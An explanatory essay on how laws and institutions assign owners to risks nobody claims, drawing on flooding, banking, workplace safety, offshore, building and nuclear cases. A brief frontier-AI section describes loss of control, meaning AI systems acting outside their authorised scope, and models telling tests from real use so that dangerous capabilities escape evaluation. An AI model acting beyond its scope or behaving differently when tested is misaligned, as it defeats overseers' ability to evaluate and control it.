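# Making someone responsible for risks that no institution claims

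## What makes a risk unclaimed, and what does owning it require?

An unclaimed risk is a serious risk that no person or body has accepted a duty to manage, and that no law or superior has assigned to anyone. Governments and firms divide their work into mandates, which define where a given body may or must act. Most familiar hazards fall within at least one mandate. Food inspectors deal with spoiled meat, for example, and fire services with burning buildings. Other hazards are newer than the mandates or cut across them. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is a recent source of such hazards. These hazards lack a risk owner, a named person or body that must manage the risk and answer for how it did so. Lawmakers and managers have tried to create risk owners through safety law, named managers in banks, lead agencies, compulsory risk assessments, risk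 registers and lawsuits against regulators that fail to act.

A blocked drain is a small example of an unclaimed risk. In *A drain on resources*, an opinion piece written after the 2007 floods, Bettison says that the drains on an average English high street may belong to the council, the Environment Agency, a water company, a landowner or a householder, and that nobody had a duty to record who owned what. A shopkeeper whose shop was flooding could call all of them, and each could sincerely say that the drain was somebody else's.

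### Three kinds of unclaimed risk

Sometimes no institution has a mandate to manage a risk. In June 2007, heavy rain overwhelmed drains in Hull. The Environment Agency supervised river and coastal flooding, but this was surface water, which collects in streets before it reaches any river. In the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Fifth Report* of 2008, British MPs wrote that no organisation, national or local, had overall responsibility for surface water flooding. The Met Office had forecast the rain, but councils lacked the information to predict which streets were vulnerable, and nobody had the job of warning residents.

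The problem with the drains themselves was different, because too many organisations looked after them. Water companies had a legal duty to drain their areas through the public sewers, while highway authorities, drainage boards and private owners looked after the rest. Each was responsible for only part of the system, so the street could still flood even if they all did their jobs properly. Thames Water told the MPs that the various bodies would "shift the problem from one place to another", and the water companies' trade body said that it was impossible to determine where a highway drain became a public sewer.

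British financial regulation had the same defect before the 2008 crisis, with far more at stake. In a 2010 consultation paper, the UK government concluded that no single institution had the responsibility, authority or powers to monitor the financial system as a whole. Two senior regulators, Adair Turner and Paul Tucker, had called this "underlap". In a second paper that November, the government set out what each institution lacked. The Financial Services Authority had too broad a remit to spot problems early. The Treasury looked after the institutional framework but had no clear responsibility for a crisis that put public money at risk. The Bank of England was responsible for financial stability but had no tools to secure it. By 2012 the government conceded that after the crisis there had been no satisfactory answer to the question "who is in charge?"

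The American legal scholar William Buzbee uses the idea of a "regulatory commons" as a general explanation for partial mandates. In a tragedy of the commons, users ruin a shared resource because no one user has reason to hold back. Buzbee applies this idea to potential regulators. When many regulators share jurisdiction over a harm, and no jurisdiction matches its causes and effects, each has an incentive to leave it alone, even when the public plainly sees the problem. Overlap can also be a safeguard, since one regulator may catch what another misses, but only if at least one of them acts.

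A risk can also go unclaimed when the body with the mandate reads it narrowly. In February 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases from new vehicles contribute to air pollution that endangers public health and welfare. All its greenhouse gas rules for vehicles rested on that finding. In a fact sheet on the decision, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), EPA concluded that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to set vehicle standards to address global climate change. The clause at issue, quoted in the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's critical analysis *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), concerns pollution that may "reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". By 2026 the agency no longer thought, as it had in 2009, that those words covered greenhouse gases.

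The new reading may be too narrow, but that is disputed. The agency argues that Congress never meant to give it this power and points to recent Supreme Court decisions on the limits of agency authority. In April 2026, 24 state attorneys general asked the agency to reconsider, partly because the final rule relied on technical work done after public comment had closed, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. The practical result, by the agency's account, is that vehicle makers no longer have any federal obligation to measure, control or report these emissions.

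The agency also argued that its rules would be futile because they could have no material effect on global climate change. Almost any single regulator could use that argument about a global risk, and if they all did, nobody would act.

### Why the gaps persist

Even a disaster may not settle who owns a risk. Parliament passed the Flood and Water Management Act in 2010, after the 2007 floods. Yet in July 2018 Defra, the environment ministry, was still committing to a review of how to determine who is responsible for surface water and drainage assets, and the reviewer's terms of reference included how the Act was working.

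Risks go unclaimed partly because of blame avoidance, which means choosing mandates, procedures or words so that people will attribute failure to someone else. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, traced it to a negativity bias among voters, who are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore work harder to escape blame for unpopular actions than to earn credit for popular ones. The tactics he lists include limiting the agenda and "passing the buck", and both are easy to use on an unclaimed risk. A minister who accepts a mandate over some rare catastrophe gets little credit in the years when nothing happens and most of the blame in the year when something does. If she declines the mandate, she can later say that the risk was not her department's responsibility.

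In *The Blame Game*, Hood found the same wish to avoid blame in the structure of organisations as well as in what politicians say to the press. Officials can design an organisation chart to protect themselves in the next inquiry. Hood also sees some good in blame, because the search for someone to blame can help establish who is responsible.

An agency's motive for declining a task is hard to prove in any one case. When the MPs took evidence on surface water, the Environment Agency welcomed a "strategic overview" but wanted it to mean leadership, co-ordination and advice, with no regulatory power over councils. It was also wary of taking on flood maps and warnings. The Agency may have wanted to avoid future blame, but it may also have been honest about what it could do. It told the MPs that forecasting technology was not yet good enough for such warnings, and the MPs themselves advised against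 giving it new duties faster than it could recruit and train people.

Even where nobody is dodging, responsibility can dissolve among the people involved. Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), described this as the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. He took the analysis further in a later essay. On the usual standard, wrote Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, a person is responsible for an outcome if her act or omission helped to cause it and she acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Officials in large organisations have a ready excuse, which is that if they had not done it somebody else would have. Thompson's reply is that an excuse good enough for one official is good enough for each of the others in turn, and then no one is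 responsible. (The futility argument about vehicle emissions has much the same shape, with regulators in place of officials.)

Thompson accepts that even after an inquiry rejects bad excuses and blames each individual fairly, the harm may be much larger than their shares of the blame combined. Blaming only the organisation is no better, since it treats all the members as equally guilty or lets them all off. The commission on the September 2001 attacks declined to blame individuals, and one of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Blame is even harder to assign for unclaimed risks, because they mostly involve omissions, and the number of people who might have acted but did not has no obvious limit.

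Thompson proposes making people responsible in advance for the design of an organisation. Investigators use a past failure to find the structural fault, and someone then appoints particular people to oversee the structure and change it or recommend changes. If disaster follows anyway, everyone knows who had that task. The overseers must be independent and knowledgeable, but Thompson admits that these requirements conflict, because the people who know an organisation best tend to have friends in it.

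Officials also seem to get little reward for prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared disasters, public spending and election returns in the United States. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not for spending on preparedness, although the researchers estimated that $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in later damage.

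More recent evidence complicates this. According to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, Martin Gilens and Tali Mendelberg surveyed 3,000 Americans in 2021 and ran a follow-up in 2023. When asked to choose, 69% preferred prevention and 20% preferred relief, and a majority wanted more spent on prevention even if that meant, for example, higher taxes. The researchers object that the earlier work inferred what voters want from how they voted, without asking them. Both findings could be true, because people may favour prevention when a researcher asks and still not notice, when they vote, that a flood was prevented. If officials have misjudged the public, as Short believes, their mistake still does damage, because they act on the reward they expect. It is unclear how far support for preventing floods and epidemics would extend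 to a hazard that has not yet caused a disaster.

### What an owner has to do

The word "responsible" has several meanings that need separating. An engineer who must keep a drain clear is responsible for managing a risk, and that duty exists before anything goes wrong. The head of her department, who must explain a flood to the councillors, is answerable to them. If a court then orders the council to compensate a shopkeeper, the council is liable, and liability arises only after harm. Each kind of responsibility can exist without the others. A company may be liable for damage its managers had no practical way to prevent, and an agency may manage a hazard for decades without anyone asking how.

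Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), gives the most useful definition of answerability. An actor is answerable when it must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is not enough, because no particular forum has to examine it. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and a body other than the forum may impose them, but Bovens argues that if no consequences are possible, the actor is only providing information.

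A risk owner must both manage the risk and answer for it, and liability is one of the consequences that may follow a failure. Whether an arrangement really creates an owner depends on five tests, which apply to every design examined below:

1. It names an owner, meaning an identifiable person or body. "Industry" or "stakeholders" will not do.
2. Its scope leaves no gap, including at the borders between organisations and between countries.
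3. The owner has power and means: authority over whoever creates the risk, and enough information, money and staff to use it.
4. Someone outside the owner's control checks the work.
5. Failure has a consequence for the owner.

Checking and consequence come from Bovens. Practical cases show most clearly why an owner also needs power and means. The Bank of England lacked them before 2008, and the MPs foresaw the same weakness in the government's plans for surface water. Councils were to write action plans assigning tasks to everyone with drains in the area, but the water companies owned most of the drains, and the MPs doubted that councils could persuade them to follow the plans. The MPs recommended giving councils a statutory duty to keep their areas drained and the power to require the other owners to co-operate.

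The tests can also conflict. If Weaver is right about blame, a heavier penalty for failure gives a prospective owner more reason to argue for a narrower scope.

Naming someone responsible for a risk can achieve little by itself. Suppose a city council worries about a power cut lasting several days, so it makes its deputy head of buildings the "lead for power resilience" and puts his name on its website. The post covers council offices and schools, but not care homes, water pumps or phone masts, which belong to others. He has half a day a week for the work, no budget, and no right to ask the grid company which districts would lose supply first. Every spring he emails a two-page note to a committee that has never discussed it. Then the power fails for four days and several residents of a care home die. An inquiry finds that he did everything in his job description, and neither he nor anyone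 else faces consequences. The council named an owner but failed the other four tests. The appointment may even have done some harm, because for years anyone who raised the subject would have been told that somebody was dealing with it.

### Frontier AI and its possible owners

Frontier AI has no fixed boundary. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, defines it by capability, with no threshold for model size or for the computing power used in training. The definition includes agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with relatively little human intervention, and groups of agents working together. This definition keeps up with the technology, but it also makes the test of scope harder to pass, because a mandate drafted around this year's models may not cover next year's.

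Deliberate misuse is the easiest of the main risks to describe. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). According to security analyses by AI companies, criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations.

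Loss of control means an AI system acts outside its authorised scope in ways its operators cannot reliably stop. Bengio and colleagues class it as a malfunction. They also warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. The likelihood of the worst outcomes remains uncertain, and according to the World Internet Conference, the conditions that could trigger them are still poorly understood.

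The same writers also describe risks that may arise across tools, organisations and social networks, where they can accumulate and amplify one another. This can happen even if no single model is faulty, so the problem of many hands applies here too, with software among the contributors.

Four kinds of institution are obvious candidates to own such a risk. A developer controls how it trains and releases a model and knows the most about it, but sees only part of what happens after release and has a commercial interest in releasing. A regulator can compel firms to act within the field its statute gives it, if its staff understand the systems. Central government can create new mandates and pay for them, but it also has the strongest incentives to avoid blame. An international body could cover a risk that crosses borders, but it would depend on states for any power over companies.

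The World Internet Conference paper proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's actual control, access to information and ability to respond. This principle is sensible for the test of power and means, but it does not determine who takes a risk that no party controls. The paper's survey of 24 countries, drawn from public information up to August 2026, suggests that governments have most to do on the later tests. Most of the countries were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

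## Can safety law make the people who create a risk own it?

Safety law makes whoever creates a risk responsible for it, and lawmakers can assign this duty without knowing what the risk will be. A person or organisation with such a duty is called a duty holder. Britain has relied on this method since 1974, so there is half a century of evidence about it.

### A general duty instead of 500 sets of rules

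In 1970 the British government asked a committee under Alfred Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board, to review the law on safety at work. Around 1,000 people a year were dying in accidents at work. The committee reported in 1972 that there was "too much law of the wrong type", a phrase that appears in History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens*. It had counted nine main groups of statutes, with nearly 500 sets of rules under them. A new rule took five years on average to get from first draft into force, and one took fifteen. Anyone who brought in a new machine or chemical in the meantime could create a danger that no rule mentioned. Enforcement was scattered too. In a 1973 House of Lords debate, printed in Hansard's *Safety and health at work*, one speaker complained that too many statutory bodies and ministries administered the law.

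Robens thought the volume of rules also encouraged people to leave safety to the state. His committee placed primary responsibility for accidents and disease on "those who create the risks and those who work with them", according to *Self‐regulation and Health and Safety*.

The committee blamed accidents largely on apathy among employers and workers. Critics soon called this explanation superficial and said that laws based on it would leave millions of people exposed to unacceptable risks. They had a point, because an employer who removes the guard from a machine to speed up production isn't apathetic, and telling him that safety is his own responsibility may not change his mind. Parliament's decision to back the new duties with criminal penalties therefore matters.

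The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work. The Act also protects other people whom the work may affect, such as neighbours and customers, and places duties on firms that design, make or supply workplace equipment. A new regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), followed in 1975.

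These duties cover hazards that no specific rule mentions. Under the older statutes, an employer broke the law only if a rule covered the danger. Under the general duty, it is enough that the employer's work exposed people to a risk. A laboratory that starts to handle a new kind of fine dust must control it from the first day, even if nobody in government has heard of the material. In a statement for the Act's fortieth anniversary, published by IPE Search, an official boasted that the Act applied equally to farming, fracking and work with nano-materials.

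The duty applies only "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal explained that an employer must reduce a risk unless the money, time and trouble of doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. A factory must fit a £2,000 guard to a saw that could take off a hand, but it need not spend £5 million on rebuilding a staircase to prevent an occasional twisted ankle.

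In most criminal cases the prosecution must prove everything. Under section 40 of the Act, however, once the prosecution has shown that the duty holder failed to ensure safety, the duty holder must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The employer is better placed to prove this because it knows what the precautions would have cost and what it considered at the time, while the inspector usually arrives after the accident.

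This reversal troubled some people because it weakens the presumption of innocence. According to Hansard's *Health and safety breaches proof*, an MP asked in 1975 for the burden to go back to the prosecution. Harold Walker, the minister, refused, arguing that defendants would already have considered what was practicable because their duty required them to. The burden is less harsh than it sounds for a firm that looked for hazards and recorded its decisions. A firm that never looked has little to offer in its defence, and this is the Act's most useful feature for dealing with unclaimed risks.

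### The default owner of a building site

General duties work less well where several firms share a site. Each firm's duty covers its own work, but the danger may come from how one firm's work affects another's. *The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015* deal with this by creating two coordinators. The principal designer controls the period before construction and must identify foreseeable risks, then remove or reduce them in the design. The principal contractor plans, manages and monitors the construction itself. If a project is likely to involve more than one contractor, the client (whoever the project is for) must appoint both in writing before construction begins.

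A client that fails to appoint a principal designer or principal contractor must carry out that role's duties itself. This makes the client the default owner, meaning the party a rule makes responsible when nobody else has been assigned the job.

Suppose a furniture company buys an old warehouse and turns it into a showroom. It hires an architect to draw the plans, a roofing firm to mend the roof and an electrician to run cables to some solar panels, each under a separate contract. The managing director has never heard of the regulations and appoints no coordinator. The roof has plastic skylights that were painted over years ago and cannot bear a person's weight. The roofers notice them and lay boards across them. They finish on Thursday and take the boards away. The electrician climbs up on Friday, sees an even grey surface, steps on a skylight and falls through.

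Under the regulations, the company was both principal designer and principal contractor all along, even though it hired professionals because it knows nothing about roofs. It should have found out about the skylights while the architect was still drawing, told everyone who would go on the roof, and made sure that the boards stayed until the last person came down. HSE can prosecute it for failing to do so and need not show that it ever agreed to take on either role. The architect can say the job was only to design a showroom, and the roofers can say they protected their own people, but they and the electrician's firm also have duties of their own, so the company's failure does not excuse them.

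The default rule ensures there is always a named owner, but it can't make that owner competent. HSE's *Q&A Briefing (6)* (2015) confirms that the principal designer's role is "automatically assigned to the client" and that the client must have the skills or organisational capability to perform it, whether or not it chose the role. The furniture company plainly does not. The rule therefore helps mainly before the work begins, by giving clients a strong reason to appoint someone who knows about roofs, but it helps less when the client has never heard of it.

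If the managing director has the same work done on his own house, the client's duties pass to the contractor, or to the principal contractor if there are several firms. A written agreement can pass them to the principal designer instead. If he appoints nobody, the designer in control of the planning becomes principal designer, and the contractor in control of the building work becomes principal contractor. The default therefore falls on whoever is paying when the client is a business, but on people who already control the work, and probably understand it, when the client is a householder. Anyone writing new default rules has to choose between these two approaches, and the construction regulations suggest choosing by which party can reasonably be expected to buy in the expertise it lacks.

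### Proving that an oil platform is safe

Some hazards are too destructive for the law to wait for an accident and then prosecute. On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, restarted a pump after maintenance, and gas condensate leaked from it. The explosions and fire killed 167 people.

Piper Alpha already had a named person in charge of safety, because the law had since 1971 required every installation to have a manager with general responsibility for safety, health and welfare on board. The requirement was introduced after Britain's first offshore rig, Sea Gem, collapsed in 1965, killing 13 people. Finance regulators have since put much more faith in named managers, but offshore the post did not make up for weak rules and weak checking. *What Difference has the Cullen Report made*, by Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, describes a regime of detailed prescriptive rules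 under the Department of Energy. Companies complied with them but had little incentive to study the particular dangers of their own platforms. In 1980 an official committee considered whether HSE should regulate offshore safety, but recommended leaving it with the department.

Lord Cullen's public inquiry reported in 1990 and made 106 recommendations. The most important were to move offshore safety to HSE and to require a safety case. This is a document in which the operator must show that it has identified the hazards that could cause a major accident and reduced the risk to people to as low as is reasonably practicable. It must also describe how it manages safety and audits its own arrangements. The installation may not operate unless HSE has assessed and accepted the document, and the operator must update it as the platform changes. Regulations brought all this into force in 1992.

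The main difference from the general duty is that an offshore operator has to satisfy an expert regulator before production starts. An ordinary employer can start work first and has to justify itself later, usually only if something goes wrong. By November 1995 HSE had accepted a safety case for every installation in UK waters, and operators had spent an estimated £1 billion on upgrades immediately after the disaster, according to Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster*.

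There has been no accident on that scale in UK waters since. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than it appears. Drilling had gone on for about 23 years when Piper Alpha exploded. If one such disaster every 23 years had been the true rate, a run of 38 years without another would still happen by luck about one time in five. (This is a crude sum, since the number of platforms has changed.)

Researchers therefore count smaller events, such as hydrocarbon releases, which are escapes of oil or gas that can lead to an explosion. Acheampong and his colleagues examined releases between 1995 and 2011, allowing for each installation's age, type, location and water depth, and found that the number fell by about 3.2% a year. They credit the safety case regime, but their results leave room for doubt. When they added the oil price to the model, the downward trend was no longer statistically significant.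 Their yearly estimates hardly change from 1995 until 2004 and only then begin to fall, a long delay for a law passed in 1992. They also had no figures from before the law, and a steady improvement in equipment could have produced much the same decline without any safety cases.

Recent figures are mixed. HSE's annual report for 2021 (HSE, 2022) recorded no offshore deaths that year and four in ten years. Hydrocarbon releases fell from 92 in 2024 to 67 in 2025, according to HSE's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025* (2026), which uses data that HSE has not yet validated. Most of that drop was in a category that companies must report only under rules inherited from the European Union. Without that category, releases fell from 62 to 56. The more serious releases fell from 27 to 19, and none was major. HSE publishes the duty holder's name beside every release, which makes clear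 whose leak it was.

In 2024, a year with no deaths, inspectors rated operators' management of risk as poor, very poor or unacceptable on 30% of the topics they assessed offshore, according to a summary of HSE's figures by Astutis, a training company. A low number of deaths may therefore partly reflect luck, and the inspectors' ratings seem a better guide to how well operators are managing the risk.

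### High-rise flats and the accountable person

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. It spread through combustible cladding fitted during a refurbishment that involved the client, an architect, a main contractor, a cladding firm and fire consultants. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that those involved in choosing the materials each thought someone else was responsible for making sure the materials were safe. It found that regulation was also divided. Several government departments shared responsibility for building rules, construction products and fire services, while councils and private firms both checked building work. The report recommended bringing these functions under a single regulator answerable to a single minister.

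The existing rules for coordinating construction work did not help because they mainly protect the people who build, maintain and clean a structure, rather than those who later live in it. A project could have a principal designer and a principal contractor and still have no one whose job was to consider how the finished wall would burn.

For buildings in use, Parliament responded with the *Building Safety Act 2022*. It applies to "higher-risk" buildings, which are at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall and contain at least two homes (The National Archives, *Monier Road Limited v Nicholas Alexander Blomfield & Ors*). Each must have an accountable person, who has to assess and manage the risks of fire and structural failure. Broadly, this is anyone who owns the common parts, such as the stairs and outside walls, or is legally obliged to repair them. Estates Gazette's *Another BSA question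 answered* describes the aim as a clear duty holder with statutory obligations. Where several people qualify, one becomes the principal accountable person, who must also prepare a safety case report for the regulator. Parliament took the idea of this report from the offshore industry and other hazardous industries.

A freeholder, head leaseholders, management companies and residents can all hold different rights in a block of flats. To settle arguments, the Act lets an interested person ask a tribunal to decide who is accountable, who is the principal accountable person, and which part of the building each accountable person must look after. Few of the other designs in safety law have anything like this, and the shopkeeper with the blocked drain had nobody to ask for a binding answer.

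The tribunal can still leave safety duties with owners who lack some of the power needed to manage the risk, because someone else runs their building. This happened at Canary Riverside, an estate in London's Docklands with five higher-risk buildings. A tribunal had appointed an outside manager to run the estate's residential parts, a step tribunals generally take because of some failing by the landlord. The landlords then asked who was accountable under the new Act. According to the judgment on The National Archives website, the first tribunal decided in December 2023 that the manager was not an accountable person. He appealed and lost, according to Estates Gazette's *Unsdorfer v Octagon Overseas Ltd and others*.

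At Globe View House, also in London, residents had used their legal right to take over the management through a company they set up. Trowers & Hamlins' *The right to be accountable* explains how a tribunal left that company solely accountable in the autumn of 2025. The test was whether a party had a present obligation to repair the common parts, and the housing association that held the head lease of 27 flats did not. This is logical, since the company controls the repairs. But such companies usually own very little, and their members are the residents the Act is meant to protect.

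The case also exposed a flaw in the drafting. CMS's *Present, extant repairing obligation” required*, a law firm's analysis, points out that the Act gives someone wrongly listed as accountable for a building no right to challenge the registration. Parliament worked hard to ensure that someone was responsible for the risks of every tall building, but seems to have thought less about what would happen if the register listed the wrong person.

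### Making the nuclear operator pay

Nuclear law settles in advance who will pay after an accident. Two groups of treaties, starting with the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, place liability on the operator of the nuclear plant. Victims claim against the operator alone, even if the company that designed the reactor or made a faulty valve was at fault. They don't have to prove that the operator was careless. In exchange, the treaties allow a cap on what the operator must pay and a time limit on claims. The operator must hold insurance or other financial security to cover its liability, and the courts of one country hear the claims.

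Victims do not have to work out which of fifty suppliers caused the accident. Insurers can concentrate their money on one policy per plant. The reactor makers wanted the arrangement to protect themselves, because few would have sold parts to a plant if one defect could bankrupt them.

Channelling liability to the operator gives suppliers less reason to be careful, because victims can't sue them, although the operator can write safety terms into its contracts and inspect what it buys. The cap leaves victims or taxpayers to bear any losses above it. Without a cap, victims can still recover only what the company can pay, plus whatever the state is willing to add. Japan, for example, channels liability in the same way but sets no cap. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the claims were more than the plant's owner, TEPCO, could pay by itself, and the government created a fund to keep the company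 solvent while it compensated people.

Channelling is also narrower than the other designs because it establishes only who pays after harm, and separate licensing law establishes who must prevent it. It does remove one defence that the Grenfell companies used against each other, since a nuclear operator cannot reduce its liability to victims by blaming a supplier.

### How much of the fall in deaths is due to the law?

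Official claims can give the 1974 Act too much credit. In 2014 HSE credited it with an 85% fall in deaths at work, from over 650 a year to 133, according to HSM Search. HSE (2026) counted 126 deaths in the year to March 2026. But over the same decades mines, shipyards and steelworks closed, and far more people went to work in offices, where there are fewer physical hazards.

*Reflections on Robens* (2022), by HSE's former chief statistician Alan Spence, is the most careful attempt to separate the 1974 Act's effect from the decline in deaths that was already under way. Spence calculated that the rate of fatal injury per worker fell by 88% between 1974 and 2019/20, or 4.8% a year. The rate was already falling by 3.5% a year in the decade before Robens, and would have dropped by nearly 80% if that trend had continued without a new law. The extra improvement still matters, because it leaves the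 death rate at a little over half of what the old trend would have produced. But in France, which had a different legal system, the rate fell by 4.4% a year. At that pace Britain's rate would have fallen by about 86%, so on this comparison the Act made little visible difference.

Non-fatal injuries are better evidence for the Act. Spence found that they fell by 4% a year from 1986/87, faster than in most comparable countries, after rising in the decade before Robens. He concludes that the regime contributed to safer workplaces, but that no overall judgement about its effect on health is possible.

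Davies and Jones were more sceptical in *Trends and context to rates of workplace injury* (2005), which HSE itself paid for. They estimated that the shift in employment between occupations would by itself have cut the rate of reported non-fatal injury by around 20% between 1986 and 2003, more than half of the actual fall of about a third. In survey data for 1993 to 2004, they also found no industry whose injury rate had fallen further than changes in its workers and jobs would predict. The rate of major injuries also varied with the economic cycle, rising by 1.4% when output grew 1% above its trend, partly because newly hired workers have more accidents.

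These two studies conflict less than they seem to. Spence accepts that the change in jobs explains a good part of the fall, but points out that other rich countries went through the same change. This addresses the change in jobs but not other explanations, such as better machinery and better medicine, which every rich country also had. The Act probably saved lives, though how many is uncertain. Accident statistics are also limited evidence about unclaimed risks, because they mostly count familiar accidents, such as falls and crushed limbs, for which inspectors had rules long before 1974. The strongest argument for a general duty concerns hazards that nobody has yet written down, and a falling death rate is poor evidence about those.

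Work-related stress is a closer test. The general duty covers it even though the Act doesn't mention it. According to Spence, the rate of work-related stress, depression and anxiety rose by 131% between 1990/91 and 2019/20. Some of the rise may be because people have become more willing to report it. Even so, it is hard to argue that a general duty was enough to control this hazard.

### Bankrupt owners and unfamiliar dangers

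A duty holder may no longer exist by the time the harm appears. In 2024, 2,146 people in Great Britain died of mesothelioma, a cancer they had developed through exposure to asbestos, often decades earlier. About 17 times as many people died of it as died in workplace accidents in the following year's count. Many of the employers no longer exist. In 2014 Parliament set up a scheme, which insurers fund through a levy, to compensate victims who cannot trace a former employer or its insurer. This in effect made the insurance industry responsible for compensation by default, but it was too late to make the industry responsible for preventing the exposure.

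Insolvency can also be deliberate. Property developers often create a separate company for each project and leave it with no money once they have sold the flats. The Building Safety Act lets a tribunal make associated companies contribute to repairs. Gowling WLG's *Can a risk rating in a fire risk assessment* reports that a tribunal ordered 76 companies, including many associated with the original developer, to contribute over £13 million to repairs at Vista Tower in Stevenage. They are jointly and severally liable, so any one of them may have to pay the whole sum if the others cannot. This approach is harsher than compulsory insurance, and it works only if at least one company in the group still has money.

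Reasonable practicability is also hard to apply when a hazard is new. Inspectors and courts generally decide what was reasonable by looking at what competent firms do. Everyone in the building trade knows to board over a fragile skylight, but for an unfamiliar technology there may be no good practice to compare with. Developers of frontier AI share this problem. Section 40 still requires the accused to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, but perhaps neither side knows what would have worked. Until something goes wrong, the firm largely decides for itself how much safety is enough. Tony Barrell, who ran HSE's offshore division after Piper Alpha, admitted in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that it often takes a major accident to focus industry and government on gaps in the rules.

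A safety case is the better tool here because the operator has to make an argument that others can challenge. It only works if the regulator has people able to challenge it. HSE could recruit engineers who understood oil platforms, and in 2021 it assessed 57 offshore safety cases and carried out 114 inspections. The new regulator for tall buildings has struggled more. Builders of higher-risk blocks need its approval before they start construction. It was supposed to decide on a new building within 12 weeks, but many applicants waited months longer. A House of Lords committee criticised the delays in December 2025, and the following month the government moved the regulator out of HSE into a body of its own. Applicants caused some of the delays by submitting incomplete designs. The regulator was also short of specialists, and it could not go faster without approving designs it had not properly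 checked.

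## Can every responsibility in a firm be assigned to a named person?

Safety law mostly places duties on organisations. Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime goes further by requiring financial firms to assign responsibilities to individual managers. It has covered banks since March 2016 and most other financial firms since December 2019. Other countries have borrowed parts of it, but none has copied it in full, according to Mondaq's *The King's Speech*.

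### Why nobody answered for the banks

In 2012, after bankers had manipulated a benchmark interest rate called LIBOR, Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, made up of MPs and peers. The commission reported in *Changing banking for good* (2013) that rescuing the banks had cost taxpayers £133 billion in cash at its peak, more than £2,000 for every person in the country. Yet regulators had rarely penalised anyone at the top. Senior bankers claimed that they had not known what was going on, or hid behind collective decisions, which is another example of the problem of many hands. The commission called these defences an "accountability firewall", because regulators could seldom get through them to an individual.

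Regulators had been vetting individual bankers for years, but the commission thought this gave only an illusion of control. Regulators approved people for jobs without anyone having to decide what each person was responsible for, so when a bank failed, there was little chance of tracing the failure to a particular person.

The commission wanted banks to assign every key responsibility to one senior individual, who would keep it even after delegating the work or taking the question to a committee. It reasoned that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) repeats this line in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. It runs the regime jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises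 how firms treat their customers and is the only financial regulator for tens of thousands of smaller firms.

### How a firm shares out its responsibilities

Anyone taking a top job at a bank, such as chief executive, head of finance or chair of the risk committee, has needed a regulator's approval first. In the year to September 2020, the Prudential Regulation Authority received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146, while firms withdrew 98. It interviewed about one candidate in twenty. It had never formally rejected anyone, since a firm can withdraw its candidate before the decision.

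Some responsibilities come with the job. The head of finance answers for the firm's financial resources, and the chief of operations for its internal systems and technology. The firm must also divide a list of prescribed responsibilities among its senior managers. The list includes the firm's culture, whistleblowing arrangements and use of outside contractors. Each manager has a statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a management responsibilities map that brings these statements together and shows who reports to whom.

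No list of jobs can cover everything a bank does, so the FCA also requires banks and other large firms to ensure that a senior manager has overall responsibility for each of their activities, business areas and management functions. That manager need not run the area from day to day, but must oversee it and answer to the board for it. A firm can appoint someone to the "other overall responsibility" function (SMF18), which Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6* defines as overall responsibility for an area, activity or function that the firm has not allocated to another approved senior manager.

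Unlike the default owner of a building site, an SMF18 exists only if the firm notices a gap and picks someone to fill it. But the prescribed responsibilities include the firm's compliance with the regime, so if the firm overlooks an area, a named manager has to answer for that failure too.

### A bank starts something new

A medium-sized bank might decide to store crypto assets for its wealthier customers. This would mostly mean guarding private keys, the strings of characters that let whoever has them move the assets. If the bank lost a key, nobody could issue a replacement.

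A committee approves the plan in March. A compliance officer then compares it with the responsibilities map and finds that four senior managers are each responsible for part of it. The chief of operations looks after the computers that will hold the keys, and the head of finance looks after the capital that the service will tie up. The chief risk officer will set a limit on how much the bank may store, and the head of private banking knows the customers. Each assumes that one of the others is responsible for the service as a whole.

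The new unit has eleven staff. Its manager can't become a "head of key business area", another of the regime's functions, because that requires a business line with at least £10 billion of assets or more than 20% of the firm's gross revenue. The bank could add the service to the chief of operations' statement, but he doesn't understand the keys, so it proposes the unit's manager, who does, as an SMF18. The bank gathers references covering six years and a criminal records check, and the FCA has three months to decide. Firms can use an unapproved stand-in for a short, unexpected absence but not for a new post, so the bank delays the launch until the summer.

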